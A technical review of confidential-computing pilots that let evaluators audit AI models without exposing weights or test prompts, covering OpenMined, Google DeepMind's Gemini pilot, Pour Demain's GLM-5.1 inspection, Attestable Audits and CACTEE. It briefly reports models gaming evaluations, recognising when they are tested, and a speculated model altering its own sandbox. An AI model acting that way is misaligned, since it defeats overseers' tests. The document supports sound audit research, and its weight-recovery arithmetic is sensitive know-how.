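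Participants in the pilot complained that the process showed them too much technical detail. They asked for something like the lock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it. This would save time, but users would have to trust whoever decides when the icon appears, so an auditor who suspects the developer may prefer to read the details.

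Reusing approvals looks like a more promising way to save time. OpenMined's guide to policies includes a custom policy that permits a set number of runs instead of just one, so a single review could cover several tests that use the same code. This would save the most time when an evaluator runs one standard test on each new version of a model, although under an exact-match policy someone would still have to approve each new version as an asset.

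### The pilot did not test the hardware's guarantees

Trask and colleagues write that "this pilot is not about the attestation process". They name the layers of the system that the hardware attests to, from the firmware up to the application, but publish no attestation report. They also describe no attempt to make the check fail, for example by presenting a modified virtual machine. The pilot therefore shows that two organizations could fit GPU attestation into a joint procedure, but it provides no new evidence about how well the attestation resists an attacker.

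The post also doesn't make clear which code the hardware measured. Beers and Toner write that the enclave produced certificates proving that it ran only the code both sides had approved. But the researcher submitted that code through PySyft, as a request to software that was already in place. The hardware may have measured the evaluation code, or only PySyft, which would then have enforced the approvals. In the second case, an auditor would have to examine PySyft first, as with the measuring program in the PAL\*M example.

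According to Trask and colleagues, the participants had to trust only whoever ran the attestation services, not the cloud provider. In the pilot, one of those services belonged to Microsoft, which was also the cloud provider.

The post's figure of less than 5% for the slowdown from confidential mode comes from someone else's work. The footnote gives the wrong title and authors, but its link leads to *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU* by Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2024), who found an overhead below 5% for most typical queries and nearly 7% for the smallest of their three models, which had 8 billion parameters. The overhead tends to grow as models shrink, and even the largest version of GPT-2 has only 1.5 billion parameters. OpenMined did not run its own job with confidential mode off, so the slowdown in the pilot is unknown.

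### What each side could still see

AISI's side could see the model's full architecture, that is, the number, type and arrangement of its layers. This was because the protocol hides data, such as weights and questions, but shows code so that both sides can approve it, and a model's architecture is normally written as code. The exposure did no harm with GPT-2, whose design is public, but developers of leading models guard their designs closely. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms, including better architectures, halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a good design is valuable to competitors. They consider the exposed architecture a significant limitation of the pilot, along with its restriction to benchmarking. The evaluator could put questions to the model and score the answers but did not examine its internals.

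OpenMined proposed hiding the architecture with deferred execution, in which a researcher writes instructions without having the model and the software later runs them where the model is held. It named NNsight, a library for studying the internals of models held elsewhere, as a possible tool.

The evaluator was also exposed, because Anthropic could read the evaluation code. Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators may need to hide their methods as well as their questions, because a developer who knows how a test measures performance can improve the score without improving the model. They point to Volkswagen, whose cars detected official emissions tests from signs such as speed and steering-wheel position and behaved differently during them. Beers and Toner report that OpenMined was developing a way to keep evaluation code private too. That would make the approval step harder, because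 the developer would be unable to read the code it was approving.

As in OpenMined's other projects up to early 2025, the developer also had the right to reject any computation. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation may be needed to support important research that a model's owner would rather decline. They also leave it to a future version to check that the audited model is the one the public gets.

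The pilot also did not go beyond a single enclave. A leading model may need many GPUs, and Trask and colleagues list several questions about clusters that they did not address, including how to schedule a large job, track its progress and divide its cost. Clusters also raise a security problem, because GPUs that share a model constantly exchange data, and someone who observes the timing of those exchanges might learn about the model's design even if every message is encrypted. Beers and Toner, whose research center at Georgetown University was an early supporter of PySyft, write that scaling up will take significant engineering but that "the foundational research challenges have already been addressed". Trask and colleagues are more cautious about their own system and list timing leaks among the problems that still need research.

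## Google DeepMind's double-blind evaluation of a Gemini model, 2026

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced that two outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its commercial models, with questions that Google couldn't see. The model ran inside GPU enclaves on Google's own cloud. The first evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, AVERI is a nonprofit that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, set up to bring standards to AI auditing. AVERI used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own prompts.

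The evaluators used OpenMined's PySyft, as in the 2024 pilot, but this time both sides had secrets to protect. Google's weights were a trade secret, and leaking the evaluators' prompts would have spoiled them for later tests.

The most detailed account is *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a technical report co-written by staff from all five organizations. Half of its 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, including Andrew Trask, who also belongs to OpenMined and was the lead author of the post on the 2024 pilot. Like that post, the report is the participants' description of their own work.

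### Why the prompts had to stay secret

A benchmark stops measuring what it should once a model has trained on its questions. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and others, who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models they examined. This can happen without cheating, because a logging system may carry prompts from a developer's public interface into a later training set even if the developer promised not to keep them.

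AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a benchmark that tests how a model responds to hazardous requests. AILuminate has more than 24,000 prompts per language, half of them public for practice and half private for the official test, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* For the pilot, AVERI drew on a reserve set that no model had processed. These prompts dealt with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's prompts were meant to elicit content that would be harmful specifically in Singapore.

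Keeping prompts secret doesn't prevent every way of gaming a benchmark. Trask and colleagues also mention a laboratory that entered 27 private variants of its model in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the one that scored best. An enclave would not have stopped this, because the laboratory needed only the scores. Google knew what kind of test was coming. Anyone can train a model on AILuminate's 12,000 practice prompts, and the enclave protects only the exact wording of the secret ones.

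### The machine and the procedure

The AVERI test ran on one Google Cloud virtual machine with a single Nvidia H100. Intel's TDX protected the machine's memory, and the GPU was in confidential mode. The virtual machine used Confidential Space, a Google product that runs a packaged program on a locked-down operating system and lets outsiders check both through attestation. It contained PySyft, Nvidia's attestation tools, and Google's software for running Gemini. Google's model server exchanged data with the other programs through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine without a network.

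Trask and colleagues describe a seven-step procedure that largely follows the 2024 pilot: the parties agree to work together, start an enclave, check its attestation, exchange mock assets, upload their code and real assets, approve each other's code, and run it. Some details are new. The party that rents the enclave can switch it off but has no other privilege. The parties can skip the mock assets if the model has a standard interface. They can also redact secret parts of their code, and they upload the real assets before approving the code rather than after.

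Evaluators rely on a temporary key pair to know that their prompts go to the enclave whose software they have checked. The enclave creates the pair as it starts and puts the public key in its attestation report. Only the software described in the report can decrypt data encrypted to that key. If a host relayed a genuine report from one machine but collected the data on another, it would receive only ciphertext.

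AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's responses and had its own staff judge them. AILuminate normally uses a group of specially tuned AI models as judges. In the report's diagram of the general method, the enclave returns only aggregate scores. AVERI therefore saw more than the method requires, though no more than a user of the public interface would see.

The announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), refers readers to the technical report for "methodology and findings". The November 2026 version of the report doesn't give scores, the number of prompts or the running time, and it describes the hardware only for AVERI's test. The report is therefore evidence about whether the procedure can work, but the public can't use it to judge how safely Gemini answered.

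The report's figure of less than 5% computing overhead comes from a 2023 Nvidia article. Trask and colleagues did not measure the slowdown for Gemini. They write that legal agreements and code review, rather than computing, are still the main bottleneck, but they give no timing to compare with the 2024 pilot's 28 minutes. A timing would have been more informative than the pilot's, since lawyers and security staff had real assets to worry about.

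The participants call Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite "frontier-class", which is generous for a small model that fits on one GPU and already had a successor. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) reported results for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in March, five months before the announcement. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is still a far more realistic test than GPT-2. Trask and colleagues expect the largest models, which they describe as beyond trillions of parameters, to need many confidential machines working together, and they leave that for later.

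### Approving code that nobody may read

The 2024 pilot protected data but exposed each side's code to the other. A company with a valuable model also wants to hide its inference code, the program that turns the weights and a prompt into an answer. But an evaluator who approves code without reading it has no assurance that the code won't copy the prompts out of the enclave.

Trask and colleagues propose a way around this. Any program is built from smaller functions, which are themselves built from smaller ones, down to functions too basic to be secret. For example, the arrangement of a model's layers may be confidential, but the layers add and multiply arrays of numbers, and open-source libraries such as PyTorch provide functions for that. Some library functions can send data over a network, but many can only do calculations.

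The developer can redact the secret parts of its code and have a tool called syft-restrict check, inside the enclave, that those parts call only functions on an approved list. None of the approved functions can send data out. The evaluator learns that the code can't export the prompts, but not what the code does. An evaluator could hide its scoring method from the developer in the same way.

Checking hidden code against the approved list works only if the code is built entirely from open-source components. Gemini's code included Google's proprietary versions of some functions, and the participants judged that replacing them would take too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or use the approved list to verify the rest. AVERI knew about this problem and accepted the arrangement.

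As a result, the pilot did not fully test the most original part of the design. AVERI had to rely on the surrounding software to keep the unread code from sending anything out. Trask and colleagues write that programs in an enclave need their outbound messaging removed or constrained, but they do not describe what constrained Gemini's. The model server used local sockets, so it needed no network to answer a prompt, but the sockets alone would not prevent another part of the code from opening a connection.

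### Google supplied the model, the cloud and the verifier

The usual argument for trusting an enclave is that the cloud provider can't defeat it alone. Trask and colleagues write that the provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude. In the pilot, however, the cloud provider was also the company the evaluators wanted to hide their prompts from.

| Part of the test | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
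| Model weights and inference code | Google |
| Physical machine and cloud service | Google |
| Operating system inside the enclave | Google |
| Service that verified the attestation report and signed the result | Google |
| CPU and its attestation keys | Intel |
| GPU and its attestation tools | Nvidia |
| Software for submitting and approving code | OpenMined |
| Prompts | MLCommons for AVERI's test, Singapore's institute for its own |

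The OpenMined row is not fully independent of the Google rows, because OpenMined lists Google among PySyft's early funders and supporters, along with Microsoft, Meta and others. This matters less because anyone can read PySyft's source code.

In the design that Trask and colleagues describe, each participant can check the evidence without having to trust a central verification service. To find out what software a hash represents, a participant can build the software from its public source and compare the hashes. If the build process always produces identical files, one honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution.

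Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot departed from this design in two ways. First, they relied on Google's services to verify the attestation report and sign the result. Second, they could not reproduce the builds of Google's operating system, because each build takes private signing keys as an input. Google publishes the source and the expected hashes, and an outside party has validated the build process, but outsiders still have to trust Google and the validator that the source produces those hashes.

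The first departure is more serious. If an evaluator relies only on the verdict of Google's service, Google could in principle sign a false verdict without help from Intel or Nvidia, so the argument from collusion no longer applies. An evaluator who obtained the CPU's original signed quote could check Intel's signature independently, leaving only the doubt about the operating system. Trask and colleagues do not state whether AVERI or Singapore's institute did this, who checked the GPU's evidence, or whether that check went through Nvidia's cloud service.

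In either case, some closed code remains that no one can inspect, including Intel's firmware for the processor. Trask and colleagues argue that this is a smaller worry because every user of the chip gets the same firmware, and an operator can't prepare a special version for one victim. The argument is sound for targeted substitution, but a flaw in the shared firmware would affect every user.

The arrangement looks strong against accidental leaks, which Trask and colleagues emphasize. Prompts reach Google's machines only in encrypted form, so they can't end up in an ordinary log, and exposing them would take either deliberate work or a fault in the code that AVERI couldn't read. This is better than a promise to delete records. Google's several roles matter more if the evaluator fears a deliberate attempt by Google to expose the prompts, because AVERI had much weaker protection against that.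 A regulator in a dispute with Google would have good reason to ask for a different verifier or a different cloud.

Google took a smaller risk than another developer would have because its weights stayed on its own infrastructure, so it needed protection only from the evaluators. In 2024 the enclave was on Microsoft's Azure, and Anthropic would have had to entrust a private model to another company's machines. OpenMined credits Google's security, legal and engineering staff with serious scrutiny of unfamiliar infrastructure, so someone at Google had to approve the release of real weights into an enclave. But the pilot provides little evidence about whether a developer would trust an enclave to protect its weights from another company that owns the data center.

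### Which model did AVERI test?

AVERI could be fairly confident that the responses it decrypted came from a model Google had loaded into an attested enclave. It had to rely on Google's word that this model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and that it was the same one Google's customers use.

The attestation did not settle the question because the weights are not among the layers that Trask and colleagues list as measured. Those layers are the firmware, the operating system's kernel and startup programs, the software that runs containers, and the application image. Google streamed the weights into the enclave separately as the system initialized. Software inside the enclave could have hashed them on arrival and added the hash to a signed report, as the measuring program does in PAL\*M, but Trask and colleagues mention no such hash.

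The model's name is also ambiguous. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists two releases in its database: *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)*, which was a preview, and *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Sep 2025)*. The technical report does not specify which version ran in the enclave. AILuminate tests how readily a model refuses dangerous requests, and two versions of a model may differ in this.

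Even with identical weights, the model in the enclave could have behaved differently from the public service. A public service can add hidden instructions to each prompt or filter the answers, and the enclave may have done neither. The inference code could also have differed, and AVERI could not read all of it. Even a complete approved list would not have ruled out such differences, since a function that can't reach the network can still change an answer.

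Google had little reason to substitute a different model in this pilot, because the published report contains no scores. A company that had to pass a safety test before selling a model would have more reason to do so, and could load a more cautious version for the test. It would know when to make the switch, because a double-blind evaluation requires the developer's help.

Google tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite through the public interface for its own published scores. An outside evaluator using the same method can test the service that customers get, without announcing it, but reveals the questions to Google. The enclave hides the questions but provides weaker evidence about that service. This tradeoff is reasonable for a benchmark whose main problem is contamination, but may not be for an audit meant to establish that a product on sale is safe.

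*Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, proposes a design that would let users verify that they are interacting with the audited model. A cheaper but weaker check would need no new hardware. The evaluator could send the same public prompts to the enclave and the public interface, then compare the answers statistically. A large difference would reveal a substitution or an extra filter, but a developer could still prepare a model that differs only on the kinds of question the developer expects in the secret set.

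Trask and colleagues also suggest a future use that attestation alone could not support. They speculate that if a highly capable model altered its own weights or its sandbox during a test, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt at once. But the hashes describe software as it loads, so a later change would go undetected unless another program kept measuring the system while it ran.

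## Pour Demain: inspecting a model's internals on eight H200s, 2026

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, worked on a test in which an auditor sees part of what happens inside a model as well as its answers, but never receives its weights. The evaluators of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could read only the model's answers. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a language model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave on eight Nvidia H200s, Hopper GPUs with more memory than the H100. Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in confidential mode, provided the enclave service.

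Pour Demain described the design in a white paper and reported the measurements in a technical brief. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) summarize both in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, a post on Tinfoil's blog. Tinfoil has an interest in showing that its service works, although the post discloses how much the inspection slowed the model down.

### What the auditor can look at

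Most outside evaluators have black-box access, meaning they send prompts and read answers. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, argues that this is becoming inadequate because models can notice that they are being tested, sometimes without mentioning it in their written reasoning. An auditor who can read the model's internal state may find signs of this that don't appear in its answers. The effect may also be hard to study in small models. *vLLM-Lens*, an announcement by the makers of the inspection tool that Pour Demain used, cites Read and others, who found that GLM-5 gamed its evaluations and that another very large model recognized when it was being evaluated, but did not find the same in smaller models.

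Pour Demain's design gives an auditor four kinds of access:

- Activation capture copies the numbers, called activations, that each layer of the model passes to the next. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect something in them, such as whether the model is lying.
- Representation steering adds chosen numbers to the activations while the model runs, to see how the answer changes.
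- Expert-routing analysis records which parts of the model handle each token (a word or piece of a word). GLM-5.1 contains many subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token.
- Input gradients measure how strongly a small change in each part of the prompt would affect the answer.

The tool, vllm-lens, is a free plugin from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, renamed in 2025) for vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. When it was announced, vllm-lens handled only the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. That is enough for capture and steering, but not for expert routing. Input gradients also require a calculation that runs backward through the layers, as in training, and vLLM is built to run models forward. AISI says that adding features is fairly easy, so Pour Demain may have extended the tool. But McCann-Sayles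 and Verma describe the tool only as copying out activations, so the demonstration probably tested no more than two of the four kinds of access.

### Deciding what may leave the enclave

As in OpenMined's pilots, the developer supplies the model, the auditor supplies the test, and the computation they agreed on runs in an attested container. Additional controls restrict and monitor what the auditor exports.

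The export controls matter much more here than in a black-box test, because activations are bulky and carry information about the weights. Take a model with 80 layers and a residual stream 6,000 numbers wide, with two bytes for each number. Capturing every layer produces

$$80 \times 6{,}000 \times 2 \approx 1 \text{ megabyte per token.}$$

A thousand prompts of 500 tokens each would yield about 480 gigabytes of activations. The weights of GLM-5.1 take up 744 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A simple limit on file size can rule out a stolen copy of the weights when an auditor exports only text, but it is of little use if the auditor may export hundreds of gigabytes of activations.

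Activations are not weights, but an auditor could work out some of the weights from them. The last step of a language model multiplies the final activations *h* by a matrix *W* to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the auditor exports both the final activations and the full scores for 6,000 tokens. With the activations as the columns of a matrix *H* and the scores as the columns of *Z*,

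$$Z = WH, \quad \text{so} \quad W = ZH^{-1}$$

as long as the activations are linearly independent. Twelve prompts of 500 tokens would supply enough data to recover *W* almost exactly. *W* is a tiny part of a large model, and the other layers are harder to recover because they are not simple multiplications. Still, the activations before and after a layer are examples of its inputs and outputs, and a competitor could train an imitation on them. Either export might look harmless to a reviewer who considered it alone, so the controls have to keep track of everything the auditor has already taken.

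Exports can also expose the auditor's prompts. The activations entering the first layer come from a lookup table with one entry per token, and the developer has that table. If the developer's staff inspected raw activations before releasing them, they could work out what the prompts were. Software that both sides have approved would therefore have to do the checking inside the enclave.

The obvious remedy is to run the probe in the enclave and export one score per prompt. This reveals very little about the weights and suits an auditor who already knows what to look for. But it makes exploratory research harder, because researchers need to examine the activations to find out what they represent.

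Pour Demain had been working on this problem for some time. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) discusses limits on what outputs reveal, rules for the flow of information, and legal safeguards. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a very similar architecture, with an export pipeline that "bounds extraction risk". McCann-Sayles and Verma report that Pour Demain demonstrated its access controls as well as the inspection tool, but they don't give a limit on exports or describe an attempt to get weights out past the controls.

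The controls also cover only one way data can leave the machine. Hopper's confidential mode leaves traffic between the eight GPUs unencrypted, including partial results from inside the model. Someone who could tap those links could read these results without the auditor's permissions.

### CUDA Graphs and the cost of inspection

Confidential mode slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% during ordinary inference and by 33.4% with vllm-lens attached. The difference comes from the way a CPU controls a GPU.

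The CPU normally sends the GPU one operation at a time, and generating a single token takes hundreds of operations. To avoid sending each operation separately for every token, vLLM uses CUDA Graphs, a feature of Nvidia's software that records the whole sequence once. For each later token, the CPU sends one instruction to replay the recording. Running the model without a recording is called eager mode.

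vllm-lens attaches hooks to the model, which are short pieces of Python code that copy the activations as each layer runs. A replay repeats only the recorded GPU operations and never runs the Python, so vllm-lens has to turn CUDA Graphs off. The CPU then goes back to sending hundreds of separate instructions per token.

In confidential mode, the GPU computes at nearly full speed, but everything sent between it and the CPU takes a slower, encrypted path. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found that starting one operation on a Hopper GPU took about twice as long with confidential mode on, or 2.6 times as long if the CPU waited for it to finish. Running from a recording requires fewer transfers between the CPU and GPU than eager mode does.

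McCann-Sayles and Verma publish timings for three set-ups.

| Set-up | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Increase | Increase for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with CUDA Graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| vLLM in eager mode | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | not given |
| vLLM in eager mode with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The times in seconds are almost certainly for a second model, which McCann-Sayles and Verma do not name, rather than for GLM-5.1. The post's table puts GLM-5.1's percentages in brackets next to different ones. The post's text gives GLM-5.1's overhead as "33-38%", but the upper figure is apparently for the unnamed model. The post also doesn't specify how much text each run processed, so the ratios are more informative than the seconds.

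Giving up CUDA Graphs slows the unnamed model far more than encryption does. With confidential mode off, the slowdown is

$$\frac{1.589}{0.445} \approx 3.6.$$

Going from the fastest set-up to the slowest adds 1.723 seconds, which can be split up by making one change at a time.

| Change | Time added | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off CUDA Graphs | 1.144 s | 66% |
| Turn on confidential mode | 0.525 s | 30% |
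| Attach vllm-lens | 0.054 s | 3% |

Even the 0.525 seconds comes mostly from eager mode, since confidential mode added only 0.049 seconds while the recording was in use. The hooks added almost no time. With confidential mode off, the run with vllm-lens was slightly faster than the run without it, which suggests that a difference of a few hundredths of a second is noise.

The 33.4% for GLM-5.1 therefore measures only how much longer an inspection takes in an enclave than on an ordinary machine. A developer comparing an inspection with normal service would see a much larger difference. For the unnamed model, an inspected run in confidential mode took 4.9 times as long as a run with neither inspection nor confidential mode. McCann-Sayles and Verma do not give the corresponding ratio for GLM-5.1.

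The loss of CUDA Graphs probably matters less when the machine handles many prompts at once, because each instruction then starts more work on the GPU. The vllm-lens developers ran 1,000 prompts through a 30-billion-parameter model on one GPU and found the tool about 20% slower than plain vLLM. Pour Demain may have timed one or a few requests at a time, which would explain much of the gap between 20% and a factor of 3.6.

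Either overhead looks bearable for an audit. The makers of vllm-lens also ran three lie-detection probes on GLM-5 over 371 examples, which took 5 minutes 43 seconds on 20 H100s without confidential mode. Taking a third longer would add less than two minutes. The slowdown would be a bigger problem for a company that wanted to inspect every answer it gave its customers.

### Recording the inspection too

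Much of the slowdown seems avoidable. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest running only the inspected layers in eager mode and keeping the rest of the model on CUDA Graphs, but leave this for future work. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes a defense that monitors a running model's activations and keeps the whole model on CUDA Graphs. The defense replaces the Python hook with a GPU operation that copies activations to a fixed place in GPU memory. Because the copy is an ordinary GPU operation, vLLM records it in the graph with the rest of the model, and every replay repeats it.

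The same operation records the number of the current step. If the number is wrong, the capture did not run, and the software refuses the request. An auditor would want a similar check, because old activations left in memory could otherwise be mistaken for new ones. The defense also evaluates the activations on the GPU. An audit built this way could send only the probe's score across the encrypted link, which would save time and fit strict export controls.

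### Public weights and no developer

GLM-5.1 has open weights, so anyone can download, run and inspect it. Fixstars' *Optimizing Inference Performance for the Open-Weight LLM GLM-5.1* (2026) describes running it on a single server with eight H200s, the same number and type of GPU that Pour Demain used. An auditor could therefore have made the same inspection without an enclave. That doesn't affect the timings, since a secret model of the same design would run at the same speed. But Pour Demain had no confidential weights to protect, and McCann-Sayles and Verma mention no developer as the other party.

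A real developer would have had to decide which layers an auditor may read, how much data may leave, and who checks it. These decisions are likely to be harder than setting up the machine. Google's pilot involved a developer with real secrets, but it used one GPU and gave the evaluators no access to the model's internals. Pour Demain's demonstration used a much larger model and included inspection of its internals, but neither party had anything at stake.

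Open weights also made the model easy to identify. McCann-Sayles and Verma write that auditors "know they're testing the correct weights", and for GLM-5.1 an auditor can compare a hash with the public files. For a closed model, the hash would have to come from the developer, as with Gemini. An auditor would also need to know whether the public service uses the same version of the weights, because compression can change a model's behavior slightly. Pour Demain must have run a compressed version, since eight H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total, too little for 744 billion parameters at the usual two bytes each.

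The next step may be a trial with European regulators. Alejandro Tlaie Boria, who did the research at Pour Demain, moved to OpenMined in September 2026 to lead its work on AI audits. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026) announced a joint event with Pour Demain in Brussels on November 16. The program included a proposal for a European pilot, and the panel included staff of the EU AI Office. According to the announcement, confidential computing adds 5–7% to inference time on a 744-billion-parameter model. That matches the June figure for ordinary inference on GLM-5.1, but the overhead was 33.4% for a run with the inspection tool attached.

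## Audit certificates that outsiders can check later, 2025–2026

In OpenMined's and Google's pilots, only the participants could check the enclave, and only while it was running. A customer or regulator who hears about the result later has to take the participants' word for it.

An ordinary attestation report covers the software that the machine loaded but not the results, so anyone who keeps a copy could attach any score to it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists checks of the signature, the measurement and the nonce. Anyone can repeat the signature and measurement checks years later, but the nonce check is useful only to someone who chose the nonce. Other readers need a signature that covers the results and a date from a source the operator doesn't control.

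An enclave can sign its results in two ways. It can put their hash in the free bytes of the CPU's report, as in the PAL\*M example, or it can create a key pair when it starts, include the public key in the report, and sign its output with the private key. The private key disappears when the enclave shuts down, but anyone can still check the signature. AICert earlier made lasting records of fine-tuning jobs by relying on a cloud provider's virtual TPM. Two newer research prototypes, Attestable Audits and CACTEE, use enclaves and can also certify how a model performed on a test.

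### Attestable Audits: prepare, audit, use

Schnabl and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Cambridge, published Attestable Audits in 2025. They assume that the company providing a model won't reveal the model's weights, that the auditor shows the test only to a regulator, and that the audit runs on a third party's machines.

Each step uses a new enclave started from a public software image. As in the Gemini pilot, the provider and the auditor check the enclave's attestation and encrypt their files to the public key it contains.

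1. **Prepare.** The provider uploads the full model, *M*. The enclave quantizes it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, and returns the smaller model, *M<sub>q</sub>*. It signs the hashes of both. The provider can skip this step if the full model fits in the enclave used for the audit.
2. **Audit.** The provider uploads *M<sub>q</sub>*, and the auditor uploads the test code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, where neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the measurements. It publishes one overall score, *R*, and a signed record that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test.
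3. **Use.** A new enclave downloads the signed records from the first two steps. The provider uploads the model that it wants to serve. The enclave hashes the model and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the records. A user can then send an encrypted prompt and get back an answer, with a signature over the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and *R*.

The signed records go into a transparency log, a public list designed so that nobody can change or remove an entry unnoticed. The enclave's software image, build scripts and the hashes are also public, but the weights and test questions stay secret.

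If the provider serves the full model but the auditor tested the quantized one, the user's software takes the hash of *M* from the signed answer, finds the record that links it to *M<sub>q</sub>*, and then finds the record that links *M<sub>q</sub>* to the score. The Gemini pilot had no such link. A user who gets a harmful reply could also use the signed answer in a complaint to a regulator, to prove that the audited model produced the reply.

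The quantization record proves only how the provider made *M<sub>q</sub>*, not that the two models behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues compared versions of one model at 2, 4 and 8 bits per weight and found 10, 12 and 11 toxic answers out of 500, respectively. The totals are similar, but the versions may not fail on the same prompts. A provider could also look for a model that behaves better when quantized than at full size.

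The paper's text and pseudocode also disagree about the audit step. The text describes a signed record that includes the score, but in the pseudocode the enclave signs only the two hashes and publishes the score separately. In a system built exactly that way, an operator could attach a false score to a genuine record. Adding the score, *R*, to the signed data would fix this.

### What the public registry adds

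A public registry gives everyone the same list of scores, so a provider can't show one result to a regulator and another to customers. It can also record when each certificate was added. Researchers keep finding new attacks on enclaves, and an attacker who extracts a signing key could forge a certificate and backdate it. A certificate logged before the attack became possible is much more credible than one that first appears afterward.

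The registry can't show audits that never reached it. The enclave publishes the score itself, but the host machine controls the enclave's network connection and could block the message. Schnabl and colleagues' threat model excludes attacks that only block communication. The auditor would probably notice a missing score, though, because they have to encrypt the questions separately for each new enclave and so know how many tests have started.

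Readers must also trust the maker of the enclave technology. The prototype runs on Nitro Enclaves from Amazon Web Services (AWS), so AWS supplies both the cloud and the signature. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware and letting readers decide which signature to trust. This would make the score harder to forge, but a flaw in any one enclave could leak the weights or the questions.

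### A small model without a GPU

The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), XSum (summarizing news articles) and ToxicChat (testing for toxic replies). They ran the same benchmarks on two ordinary CPU machines and an Nvidia L40S GPU, all without an enclave.

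| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | L40S GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine price per hour (US dollars) | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens (US dollars) | 5.80 | 2.61 | 3.01 | 0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as ordinary CPU inference. The baseline is the four-core machine without an enclave:

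$$\frac{5.80}{2.61} \approx 2.2$$

Most of the cost increase comes from renting a machine twice as large. A Nitro enclave takes its cores and memory from a host machine, which must keep some to run itself, so Schnabl and colleagues paid for eight cores to give the enclave four. The enclave itself added little to the cost, since it generated tokens only about 10% more slowly than the ordinary four-core machine.

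They also state that the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but their own figures don't support this. That is roughly the ratio between the ordinary four-core machine and the GPU. For the enclave, the ratio is

$$\frac{5.80}{0.12} \approx 48.$$

Even this comparison isn't like-for-like, because the GPU ran the model at 16 bits per weight. The extra precision probably explains part of its higher MMLU score.

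Nitro Enclaves have no GPU, which severely limits the size of the model. At 1.84 tokens per second, generating 100,000 tokens takes about 15 hours, compared with 8 minutes on the L40S. A model with 400 billion parameters would need about 200 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per weight, and the prototype's machine has about 33. Even if the model fit, the same four cores would produce roughly one token every 30 seconds, assuming speed falls in proportion to size.

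The protocol doesn't depend on Nitro. Schnabl and colleagues expected confidential GPUs to help, but they thought models would still have to fit on one GPU. That limit is out of date, since Pour Demain has run a much larger model on eight confidential H200s. An 8-billion-parameter model would fit on an H100 without being shrunk, so the prepare step would matter only for larger models.

### CACTEE: lasting and passing properties

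*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) describes a more general system built at Nokia Bell Labs. It issues certificates for datasets, models and software, and it can use an H100. One intended use is the sale of confidential datasets, where a buyer could check from the certificate that a dataset has certain properties before paying for it.

They distinguish persistent properties, which belong to the asset, from ephemeral ones, which belong to the computation. The number of images in a dataset is persistent, because anyone who obtains the dataset can count them again. Where a computation took place and how much energy it used are ephemeral. The system has to record these at the time, because nobody can measure them afterward, even with an unchanged copy of the asset.

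Many facts that interest regulators, such as the amount of computation used in a training run, can be observed only while they happen. A benchmark score can in principle be checked later by rerunning the test, but not by an outsider who can't get the model or the questions. For that outsider, a record made during the test may be the only evidence of the score.

CACTEE runs a small controller in an SGX enclave and does the main work in a confidential virtual machine with an AMD processor and an H100. Only the controller has administrative access to the virtual machine. The company operating CACTEE can start and stop the machine but can't log in and change it.

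The owner of an asset uploads it along with public code that computes the property. The virtual machine runs this code without network access, hashes the inputs, code and outputs, and sends the hashes to the controller. The controller adds the hashes of CACTEE's software and the location, then signs everything with a key that appears in its SGX attestation. A reader checks Intel's signature on the attestation, uses the key in it to check the controller's signature, and compares the hashes with the expected values.

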